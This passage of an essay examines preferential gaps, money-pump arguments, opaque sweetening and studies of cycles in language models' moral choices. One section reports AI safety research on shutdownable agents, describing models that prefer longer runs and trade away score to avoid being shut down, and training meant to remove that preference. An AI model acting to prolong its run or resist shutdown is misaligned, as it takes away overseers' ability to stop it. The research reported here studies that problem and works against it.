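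| Regularly choosing A over A+ | no | no | no | no |
| A position effect between A+ and A | no | no | no | no |
| An even split with B after a very large improvement | only if the values never trade off | no | no | no |
| Considered judgements of "better" that form a cycle | no | no | no | no |

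## Whether it is irrational to have preferential gaps

Picking arbitrarily between options when one has a preferential gap does no harm on a questionnaire, but it can when the choices have consequences. Suppose the hospital's board has a grant for programme A+. A health ministry offers to exchange it for a grant for B, and then to exchange B for A. The board has a preferential gap each time and accepts both offers, so it ends up with A, though it prefers A+.

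This is the value pump that Chang and Broome discuss, set up as a series of trades. Philosophers call it a *money pump*. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, an agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Completeness is one of the theory's four axioms, so an agent with gaps doesn't fit that description. If money pumps show that gaps are irrational, then Raz's and Chang's choosers are irrational unless they fill in their gaps.

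### The decision tree

If the board knows about both offers beforehand, it faces a small decision tree. It can keep A+ or exchange it for B, and if it takes B, it can then keep B or exchange it for A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that nothing in this tree forces the board to lose. It may keep B, in which case the ministry has only swapped one grant for another, which it may not have wanted to do.

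Gustafsson still thinks the board should keep A+. He argues that making both exchanges is irrational because the board would knowingly give up something for nothing, so at least one of the exchanges must be irrational. Exchanging B for A isn't, because A+ is gone by then and the board doesn't prefer B to A. The mistake must therefore be giving up A+. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up A+ is a mistake even if the board then stops at B. The board risks ending with A by giving up A+, and it can't get anything it prefers to A+.

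This rule of caution protects the board from the simple money pump, but not in every decision tree. Suppose the ministry has two lists of grants, one with A and B, the other with A+ and B−, a slightly worse version of B. The board must choose a list and then a grant from it. Whichever list it chooses, it may pick a grant that is worse than one on the other list, so the rule doesn't favour either list. But the ministry can't rely on the board to pick such a grant.

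### Turning caution into a loss

Gustafsson's strongest pump exploits the board's caution. The board again starts with A+ and knows that the ministry will make up to four offers. A− is slightly worse than A, and the board has a preferential gap between every version of A and every version of B.

| Offer | If the board accepts | If the board refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it gets A | it hears offer 2 |
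| 2 | it gets A− | it hears offer 3 |
| 3 | it gets B | it hears offer 4 |
| 4 | it gets B− | it keeps A+ |

The board could keep A+ by refusing every offer. Gustafsson thinks it won't, because it would reason backwards from the last offer.

At offer 4, the board has a gap between B− and A+, so it might choose either. At offer 3, it can take B or go on and risk getting B−. Going on can't get it anything it prefers to B, so the cautious choice is to take B. At offer 2, it is therefore choosing between A− and B, and might take either. At offer 1, it can take A or go on and risk getting A−. Going on can't get it anything it prefers to A, so it takes A, even though it could have kept A+.

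Here the board's preferences, together with the rule of caution, require it to accept the loss. Gustafsson adds that a longer version, with many rounds and gradually smaller payments, could make an agent pay a large sum at the start. It doesn't matter to him that no ministry is likely to behave like this, because he thinks that whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on which offers they happen to get.

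The argument relies on *Decision-Tree Separability*, Gustafsson's name for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Without it, he couldn't say that the board might take B− at offer 4 after refusing B. Most replies to his argument deny this principle or find a way around it.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

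In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley proposes a simple policy of never choosing an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down. A board that follows this policy and has given up A+ for B won't then exchange B for A. It doesn't prefer A to B, so keeping B doesn't go against its preferences.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the board has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only if it preferred Y to Z but considered Y worse than X. Z would then be worse than X too, so a board that looked ahead would not have turned down X, because doing so could only lead to something worse.

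The policy also stops the four-offer pump. By offer 4 the board has turned down B, so it can't take B− and keeps A+. It can't accept offer 2 either, because A− is worse than the A it turned down at offer 1. So if it refuses offer 1, it will end up with B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so caution now favours refusing.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) develops a similar idea into a formal rule. The agent considers whole plans and sets aside those it finds unacceptable now. It then chooses a remaining plan that no other remaining plan beat earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule isn't forced into a sure loss and doesn't incur one by picking arbitrarily. The result also covers decisions that involve chance.

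The drawback of Thornley's policy is that it makes what a board may choose depend on its past choices. Two boards might have the same preferences, both hold B and both be able to exchange it for A. If one gave up A+ to get B, while the other had B from the start, the policy forbids only the first from taking A. To Gustafsson this looks like worrying about a sunk cost, since A+ is gone whatever the board does now.

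*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* makes the same objection, comparing the policy to finishing a half-built canal only because of the money already spent on it. But if finishing the canal and abandoning it are equally good, the paper allows the builder to let her past spending break the tie, although she doesn't have to. It likewise allows someone with a preferential gap to use past options to decide, as long as rationality doesn't require it.

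That exception gives Thornley most of what he needs, because he is asking how capable artificial agents will behave, and an agent that always breaks ties this way will avoid the loss whether or not rationality requires it to. Gustafsson can reply that his argument for caution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. On his view, a board that is certain it will stop at B still makes a mistake by giving up A+.

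This is hard to believe. Giving up A+ seemed reckless because the board might go on to take A. If the board knows it won't take A, it is just exchanging A+ for B, and it has no preference between those.

Another worry is that an agent that keeps respecting its past choices will gradually come to behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen shows that this effect is limited. None of the agent's gaps get filled unless it meets options it hadn't foreseen, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much filling can occur.

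He also warns against inferring preferences from a choice already under way. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay when it set off.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

The board could instead decide at the outset to exchange A+ for B and then stop, and carry out that plan. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects to several versions of it:

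- If the board keeps to its plan even when it prefers to do something else, it acts irrationally.
- If adopting the plan makes the board prefer B to A, the gap has disappeared. The board has avoided the loss by giving up the preferences that Gustafsson criticises.
- If adopting the plan makes the board unable to take A, it had an option that the original tree didn't include. Odysseus had such an option when he could have his crew tie him to the mast.

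Another version, which seems better suited to preferential gaps, requires the board to follow its plan unless it prefers not to. The board has no preference between B and A, so it stops at B. Gustafsson agrees that this version would block his argument if it were a requirement of rationality, but he can't see what would be wrong with abandoning the plan.

When a board that planned to refuse all four offers reaches the last one, its original reason for ruling out B− is gone. It never preferred A+ to B−, and it ruled out B− only because it could have had B, which is no longer available. Merely having made a plan doesn't seem to give it another reason to rule out B−.

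Gustafsson may be right that abandoning the plan wouldn't be a mistake at that point. But the board only needs to be able to rely on itself to follow the plan, even if it isn't required to, and its preferences don't prevent this. Planning has the same drawback as Thornley's policy, because two boards with identical preferences and options will choose differently if they made different plans.

In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also argues that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. His puzzle concerns a person who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. He concludes that the relationship between what someone prefers and what they may rationally choose is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

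### Accepting that a rational agent may lose

A defender of gaps could also deny that the loss shows anything wrong. In the simple pump, the board could have refused either exchange, and perhaps the mere possibility of a loss isn't evidence against its preferences. But a board that was indifferent between A+ and B wouldn't run this risk, because it would prefer B to A.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* concludes that a board that trades A+ for B and then B for A is no less rational than one that stops at B. Its argument compares two situations in which an agent must choose between A and B. In the first, the agent has turned down A+ for B, so it should keep B if a foreseeable loss makes a series of choices less rational. In the second, the agent has turned down B+, an improved version of B, for A, so by the same reasoning it should keep A.

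Both agents are choosing between A and B. If only the available options matter, B can't be the more rational choice for one agent and A for the other. The paper therefore gives up the idea that a foreseeable loss makes a series of choices less rational.

It supports this conclusion by comparing the agent's earlier and later choices to the choices of two players in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Neither player makes a mistake by betraying, yet both end up worse off than if neither had.

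This reply is hard to accept because it implies that the board could lose any amount without ever choosing irrationally. After exchanging B for A, the board could exchange A for B−, then B− for A−, and so on, as long as it has a preferential gap at every step. The comparison with two players is also imperfect, because neither player controls what the other does, whereas the board can decide now how it will respond to the next offer.

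The money pumps give an agent with preferential gaps a good reason to keep track of the options it has turned down and let them affect its later choices. They don't show that it must fill the gaps, which would be a larger concession.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a puzzle that involves only one choice, so a policy about past options can't solve it. Suppose a woman has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't make her prefer it to the other. Someone puts them in two closed boxes, tossing a fair coin to decide which goes where, and adds a dollar to the left-hand box. She knows all this, but not how the coin landed.

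| Coin | Left-hand box | Right-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | egg and $1 | album |
| Tails | album and $1 | egg |

It seems obvious that she should take the left-hand box. Each box gives her an even chance of the egg and an even chance of the album, and the left-hand box also gives her a dollar.

But suppose she thinks about what the boxes might contain. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between the egg with a dollar and the album. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the album with a dollar and the egg. She knows that in either case she would have no preference if she could look inside, so it is hard to see why she should have one now.

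Hare favours taking the dollar. One way to defend this answer is to consider every way of filling in her gap by assigning values to the items. Let the egg be worth *e* to her, the album *w* and the dollar *d*. The left-hand box then has an expected value of (*e* + *w*)/2 + *d*, and the right-hand box (*e* + *w*)/2. The left-hand box is therefore better by *d*, whatever the egg and the album are worth to her.

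Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, reaches the same answer by comparing the odds. One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Bader argues that people should choose by this test even when they can't compare all the possible prizes. Here, each prize in the right-hand box has an equally likely match in the left-hand box that is the same except for the extra dollar.

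Other philosophers think she may take either box. They can say that she should defer to the preferences she would have if she knew everything relevant, and that she would then have no preference between the boxes. But her informed self could lack a preference without advising her to ignore the dollar, because her informed self would be comparing an egg with an album, whereas she is comparing two gambles with the same chances of each.

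Repeating the choice also favours taking the dollar. If she faced 100 pairs of boxes, she would expect about 50 eggs, 50 albums and $100 from always taking the left-hand box, and about the same number of eggs and albums but no money from always taking the right-hand one.

Someone who thinks gaps are irrational can explain the puzzle more simply. If her preferences were complete, she would either value the egg at least as much as the album, and so prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, or value the album more, and so prefer the album with a dollar to the egg. The puzzle requires her to lack both of these preferences, so it arises only for people with gaps. *Hard Choices Made Harder* (Doody 2022) generalises the problem and proves that no decision theory for such people can jointly satisfy a handful of individually plausible conditions.

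Taking the dollar therefore creates a difficulty for defenders of gaps, who must say that a person can reasonably prefer one box while knowing that she would lose that preference if she looked inside. If she opens both boxes before choosing, she might also act against her original preference for the left-hand box by picking the right-hand one, however the coin landed. Planning helps here too, since she can avoid this by deciding on the left-hand box beforehand and keeping to her decision.

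### Building agents with gaps on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want artificial agents to have preferential gaps. They worry that an agent that prefers longer runs because it can achieve more in them will resist being shut down. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. He proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

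In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a method that reduces a model's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In one training prompt, the best short run earns a score of 7 out of 10 and the best long run earns 10, and the model should choose each half the time. On 500 new prompts, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5 to 48.7 per cent, and Llama's from 78.9 to 50.2 per cent. Both still almost always chose the better of two runs of the same length. In a new kind of task, the models could accept lower scores to make a longer run more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

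These results show that a developer can produce the pattern deliberately, so a model that splits its choices evenly isn't necessarily malfunctioning. But Cullen and colleagues count random choice between two options as lacking a preference, so the results don't show that the models have gaps in any deeper sense. Even so, the even split isn't ordinary indifference if the model chooses a long run scoring 10 over one scoring 8 but doesn't prefer either to a short run scoring 7.

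Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this design wastes opportunities, because the agent keeps choosing at random between short and long runs even when the long run would achieve vastly more. Cullen and colleagues report that their reinforcement-learning agents, which collect coins in a simple grid, were 11 to 18 per cent more useful on new tasks than conventionally trained ones. But their measure compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose, so it leaves out what the agent loses by choosing the short run, which is Thorstad's concern. They acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise that total would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown to get them.

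## Cycles in the moral choices of language models: one noisy ranking, several rankings or none

Most language models are not specially trained to have preferential gaps, yet their moral choices often contain cycles. These cycles may arise because a model has one ranking but applies it with random errors. The model may instead have several rankings and follow different ones from question to question, like the jurors in Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison. Or it may have no stable ranking, so its answers depend on things like which option comes first. Researchers have found evidence for each explanation.

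### One ranking with random slips

*Utility Engineering* makes the best case for a single ranking. It tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed cycles, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were random.

The paper then gave each outcome x an average score μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x), and fitted this formula to the choices:

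P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ turns the result into a probability, like F in He and Natenzon's model. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with separate lists of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

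This is strong evidence that the models' choices are far from random, but weaker evidence about hard moral choices, because many of the 500 outcomes are easy to rank against each other, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact. The 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so even if only 1 per cent were cyclic, there would be about 200,000 cycles, which could be concentrated in the hard cases.

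The paper also treats decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, and larger models were more decisive. But a model exactly indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and look as indecisive as possible.

The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. *Utility Engineering* concludes that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and counts such pairs as even splits, which makes the fitted rankings more accurate. The example suggests that order matters only in close comparisons, but the sums are too far apart to show whether GPT-4o is exactly indifferent at $3,000 or has a preferential gap.

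Other researchers doubt that we can learn much about behaviour from a ranking found this way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that the preferences inferred from those choices described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) report a separate problem in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

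An earlier study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024), looked for a single ranking in models' answers to moral questions. It asked 39 models whether five things are morally acceptable, such as withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers to the five questions, and the available combinations changed each round. If a model always chose the available combination it ranked highest, its choices would never contradict each other.

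No model was perfectly consistent, so Seror compared each one with simulated models that chose at random. Seven of the 39 were more consistent than 95 per cent of the simulations, whereas chance alone would produce about two. This is some evidence that a minority of models have moral rankings. The test may have missed rankings in other models, because a model's favourite combination was often missing from the 100 on offer.

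### Several rankings

Chawla and colleagues argue that many inconsistencies in models' choices come from several rankings, each internally consistent. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which pedestrian to sacrifice, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

They first tested whether one score per item, plus random noise, could explain the choices. They measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong transitivity on average, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers in which the probability for each pair depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. It remained when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so it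 didn't come only from pooling different prompts.

Chawla and colleagues present this as evidence against approaches like the one in *Utility Engineering*. But strong transitivity follows only if every option has the same amount of noise, and the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the amount vary. Suppose a model gives the hospital's improved programme A+ an average score of 1, and gives A and B an average score of 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and A+ but 10 for B. The model will then choose A+ over A almost always, A over B half the time, and A+ over B only 54 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity fails, although the model has a single ranking with A+ on top.

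A real cycle would be better evidence, because the formula always favours the option with the higher average score and so cannot produce one. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

To look for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model with up to five components. For each comparison, it first draws one of the components, each of which has its own score s(x) for every item. With probability α, it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it chooses according to the difference in scores. Within one component, this gives:

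P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

They fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single component did, and the gains were largest for the pedestrians and the half-lives.

In data from people who had answered the same kind of dilemma, the largest component, with a weight of 59 per cent, favoured children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26 per cent, favoured doctors, executives and people crossing legally. These look like two recognisable moral outlooks, which is unsurprising in answers pooled from many people.

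The models' components are less convincing as moral outlooks than the human ones. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only one, which resembled the largest human component. The older Gemma 3 12B had about two, but Chawla and colleagues could not interpret either as one of the human outlooks. For example, one combined saving pregnant women with sacrificing a child in a stroller.

### The half-life control

The two factual tasks test this reading. Isotopes have a correct order of half-lives, so if a model appears to have several rankings of them, those rankings can't reflect plural values. The table gives the effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

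| Rater | Pedestrians | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – |

The fitting procedure did not converge well. Values close to 5 are also uncertain, because the method was less accurate in tests on artificial data with five true components.

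Qwen 2.5 had more components for half-lives than for pedestrians, and OLMo 3 had twice as many for city populations as for pedestrians. Extra components in a factual task can come from conflicting answers. Denver, for example, is the third-largest city in two of DeepSeek-R1's components but 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", while they attribute the components in moral tasks to plural values. But the number of components can't justify explaining the two kinds of task differently. That would require components that make moral sense, as the human ones do.

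Failures of strong transitivity don't show that there are several rankings either. On half-lives, OLMo 3 had a single component but one of the largest shortfalls of any model on any task.

Qwen 3.6 gives the most useful comparison. On city populations it had almost no excess shortfall and close to one component, so it can apply a ranking consistently when it has learned the facts. Yet its shortfall on pedestrians was one of the largest, so general carelessness doesn't explain its moral choices. Its half-life answers also seem to come from about three rankings, although that estimate is uncertain. Its moral choices therefore look like its answers to a factual question that is hard for it, which is also what we would expect if there were a hidden moral ranking.

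### No stable ranking

Wasson and colleagues doubt that most models' moral choices show a stable ranking. They tested five models at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gives 60 sets of choices with 21 pairs each. A set fits a single ranking if the model favours the higher-ranked violation in every pair, and fits it firmly if the model does so with a probability of at least 90 per cent in each pair.

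| Model (12 sets each) | Fits one ranking | Fits one ranking firmly | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The test is demanding, so these numbers are better than they look. With seven principles, there are 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in every pair, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24 per cent, fit a ranking. If each choice had been a coin toss, we would expect none of the 60 sets to fit.

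Most of the 24 sets that didn't fit a ranking came close, and 15 of them contained only one cycle. Each set contains 35 triples of principles, about nine of which would form cycles if the choices were random. Across all 60 sets, the full results contain 39 cycles in 2,100 triples, a rate of 1.9 per cent. That isn't far from the figure of under 1 per cent in *Utility Engineering*, even though Wasson and colleagues used harder comparisons. The results seem to disagree partly because *Utility Engineering* counts individual triples, while Wasson and colleagues require a whole set to be free of cycles.

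The effect of presentation order is stronger evidence against a stable ranking. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and level of severity, and the ranking or the list of cycles changed in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

That count includes both small and large changes. GPT-5.2's results changed in three of its six comparisons, but only because one or two pairs of neighbouring principles swapped places. In one case, the model reversed its answer on which is worse, spraying graffiti on a courthouse or drunkenly propositioning everyone in a bar. Human raters had scored these 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5 for wrongness, so it would not be surprising if the order of the question affected the answer.

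In Grok's most severe set, however, reversing the order flipped 20 of the 21 comparisons. With the original order, Grok ranked a man stopping his wife from leaving home or seeing other people as the worst violation, and an American ambassador joking about how stupid Americans are as the least bad. With the order reversed, the joke became the worst and the husband's behaviour the least bad. Every choice in the reversed set was at least 90 per cent firm.

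A habit of answering "1" would produce this result only if the worse violation had originally come first in nearly every pair. Another possible cause is that the answers "1" and "2" were matched to the wrong descriptions after the swap. Llama 4 and Gemini also each have a set in which 20 of 21 comparisons flip. The underlying probabilities are published and should be checked before anyone relies on these extreme cases. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek have no such reversals, but order still changed the results in 8 of their 12 comparisons.

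The rankings also changed with severity, but this needn't be an inconsistency, because each level uses a different description for each principle. A model that ranks fairness above liberty at one level and below it at another is comparing different acts. Human raters also judged the violations of physical care more serious than those of loyalty at every level, so a model that usually puts physical care first and loyalty last may be ranking the seriousness of the acts, not the principles.

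*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of options in 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions that reflected different moral values. A model had to accept or reject a single action, or choose among two, three or all six. With all six available, every model most often chose actions that reflected care or fairness. But GPT-4o accepted the action based on sanctity fairly often when it was the only option, and rarely chose it from a longer list. Llama 3 70B rejected the action based on authority when it was the only option, but often chose it from a list.

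Jotautaitė and colleagues count both patterns as inconsistent, though neither has to be. For GPT-4o, an action may be acceptable and still rank below another. Llama's pattern is harder to defend, because the dilemmas were meant to offer six attractive actions, but it would be consistent if Llama ranked doing nothing above all six.

### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini fitted a mixture after averaging, although none of its 12 sets did on its own.

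A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers questions about A, B and C in two sets.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% | a cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 30% | 30% | 95% | the opposite cycle |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 52.5% | the ranking A, B, C |

Neither set fits a ranking or a mixture of rankings, because both sets violate the triangle inequality. But their average fits both a ranking and a mixture of rankings, because the two cycles run in opposite directions and largely cancel out. The small imbalance that remains looks like a weak preference for A over B and B over C.

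If each set of choices fits a mixture of rankings, their average fits the mixture formed by pooling those rankings. Averaging also tends to pull probabilities towards one half, and a model that chose every option exactly half the time would fit a mixture perfectly. Pooled data therefore make the mixture view look better supported than it is. Averaging can make a single ranking fit either better or worse. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets each fit a ranking but their average contains a cycle.

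For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the rankings in their separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking appears in its results at the fourth level of severity, with both presentation orders.

*Utility Engineering* averages a model's answers over the two presentation orders before fitting its scores. If the model answers "A" both times because it has no preference, averaging gives a sensible result. But if it follows a different ranking in each order, the average describes neither ranking.

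### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predict moral choices better than a single ranking. In a study that differed in almost every respect, Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture fitted only 13 of 60 sets, and concluded that there was little evidence for one.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
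| Models | seven open-weight models, some of which reason before answering | five widely used models with reasoning switched off |
| Options | 50 types of pedestrian | seven principles, with six descriptions of each |
| Source of the probabilities | counts of repeated answers | the model's probabilities for its first token |
| Pooling | four wordings and both orders | none in the main tests |
| Test of a mixture | whether it predicts unseen pairs better than one noisy ranking | whether it reproduces all 21 probabilities |

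Any probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' mixture model can produce would pass Wasson and colleagues' test, whether the model has one component or several. Probabilities that fail the test therefore count against a single noisy ranking of this kind as much as against several rankings. Predictive accuracy is a less strict standard, since a mixture can predict better than its rivals without being exactly right.

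A model with a very firm ranking can also fail the exact test. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time, and A over C 95 per cent of the time. It clearly has a ranking, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, just above the triangle inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. This seems to happen in practice, because Llama 4's only firm set failed the mixture test.

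Pooling answers across wordings and orders may also explain part of the disagreement. Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity separately for each wording and order, but fitted their mixture to the pooled answers. If a model follows one ranking when the prompt assigns it a role and another when it doesn't, the fitted mixture could have two components even though the model never switches rankings under a fixed prompt. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording and order would show whether this happened.

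Even a good fit wouldn't show that the model has several rankings inside it. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They suggest checking the components against the model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

Reasoning could matter a great deal. Wasson and colleagues switched it off because they can't extract token probabilities after a model has deliberated, so they measured something like a first reaction. They cite research in which a model's first-token probabilities didn't match its written answers, and in which models that could elaborate reached different conclusions. A model that works through a dilemma might detect conflicts among its answers. It might also write a different argument each time and so follow a different ranking, in which case a mixture of rankings would fit better.

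The results from Chawla and colleagues suggest that reasoning isn't enough to make models consistent. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, and its moral choices still fell well short of strong transitivity. But it has only 14 billion parameters, so this is limited evidence about larger reasoning models.

### How people compare

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline for the three tests that Wasson and colleagues later used on language models. All 28 participants' choices were consistent with both one noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings. The version of the noisy ranking that allowed only rare errors did poorly, and a statistical comparison favoured the mixture.

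The models faced a stricter test than the people did, so it isn't fair to compare most models' failure with every person's success. The tests on people allow for chance, whereas Wasson and colleagues left the models so little room for error that a lean of 50.1 per cent in the wrong direction could break a ranking. They also cite the human study as an example of research that pools responses. When they pooled the models' responses in a similar way, four of the five models passed too, with physical care first and loyalty last, as for most of the human participants. Nobody knows how many of the 28 people would pass a test as strict as the models'.

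Other studies of people give mixed results. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports orderly answers from people who judged 21 versions of a wartime dilemma about how many civilians to sacrifice. But *Moral preference reversals* (2024) shows that people's moral judgments can completely reverse from one task to another, and suggests that people sometimes construct them on the spot. If so, an unstable ranking doesn't distinguish models from people, though this similarity is no reason to trust the judgments of either.

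### Which cycles incommensurability could explain

A preferential gap can contribute to a three-choice cycle only if at least two of the choices are picks, because two transitive preferences would determine the third. The GPT-OSS cycle may meet this condition. The model strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete, and if its other two choices were nearly even, it could have one preference and two gaps. As in the small-improvement argument, exact ties couldn't produce this pattern.

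Drawing from several permissible rankings explains the data from Wasson and colleagues less well. None of the 24 sets that contain cycles passed the mixture test, so this process can't fully explain any of them. Some may have failed by a tiny margin, or because of choices outside the cycle. A model that has gaps in its ranking and picks by habit could still have produced these choices, since its choices need not fit any mixture.

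The most interesting cycle in that study involves three minor wrongs: a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and a retired general saying he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced a cycle among these three in both presentation orders. If it ran in the same direction each time, as the paper's notation suggests, a habit of choosing the first option can't explain it. Because the wrongs are minor and very different in kind, two of the three pairs might be incommensurable, with something other than position deciding the choice.

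If each choice in that cycle had a probability above two thirds, gaps in the model's ranking could produce the cycle only if the model also followed a fixed habit, such as the hospital board's rule of using efficiency only when fairness doesn't decide. Incommensurability would then explain why the model needed a second rule, but the rule itself would produce the cycle.

None of these accounts justifies Grok's reversal, if it is real. A reasonable judge might hesitate between graffiti and a drunken proposition, but not between a husband who imprisons his wife and an ambassador who makes a bad joke.

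## Indecision and sweetening in language models: what has been tested and what would decide

Most of the cycles in the previous section came from forced choices. Some studies let models avoid choosing, for example by flipping a coin, but models and people do this for several reasons, only some of which relate to incommensurability.

### People who would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 answered the same 15 questions but could also choose to flip a coin.

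The second group flipped a coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. The rate ranged from 11 to 56 per cent across questions. On the question with the most coin flips, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, so the forced choices alone would have made the question look easy.

People who decline to choose often still lean one way. If those who flipped the coin had no leaning, they would have split evenly when forced to choose, so counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should match the result in the group that had to choose. Counted this way, the more popular patients get 77 per cent of the votes, but they got 83 per cent in that group, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and the coin didn't change anyone else's answers, about 71 per cent of the flips would have become votes for the more popular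 patient.

Some of the flips only resemble insensitivity to sweetening. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. In the small-improvement argument, this would be a choice between A+ and A, with no B. Someone who flips a coin doesn't think that one drink fewer gives a patient a better claim to the kidney, so for her it isn't a sweetener.

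In a second experiment, 132 people answered 40 questions each, and 106 of them flipped a coin at least once. The researchers fitted five simple models of when a person flips: when the patients' overall scores are too close, when they are too far apart, when both are low, when both are high, or when neither patient is better in every respect. The "too close" model fitted best for 29 people and the "both high" model for 22. A neural network included as a benchmark fitted best for another 30.

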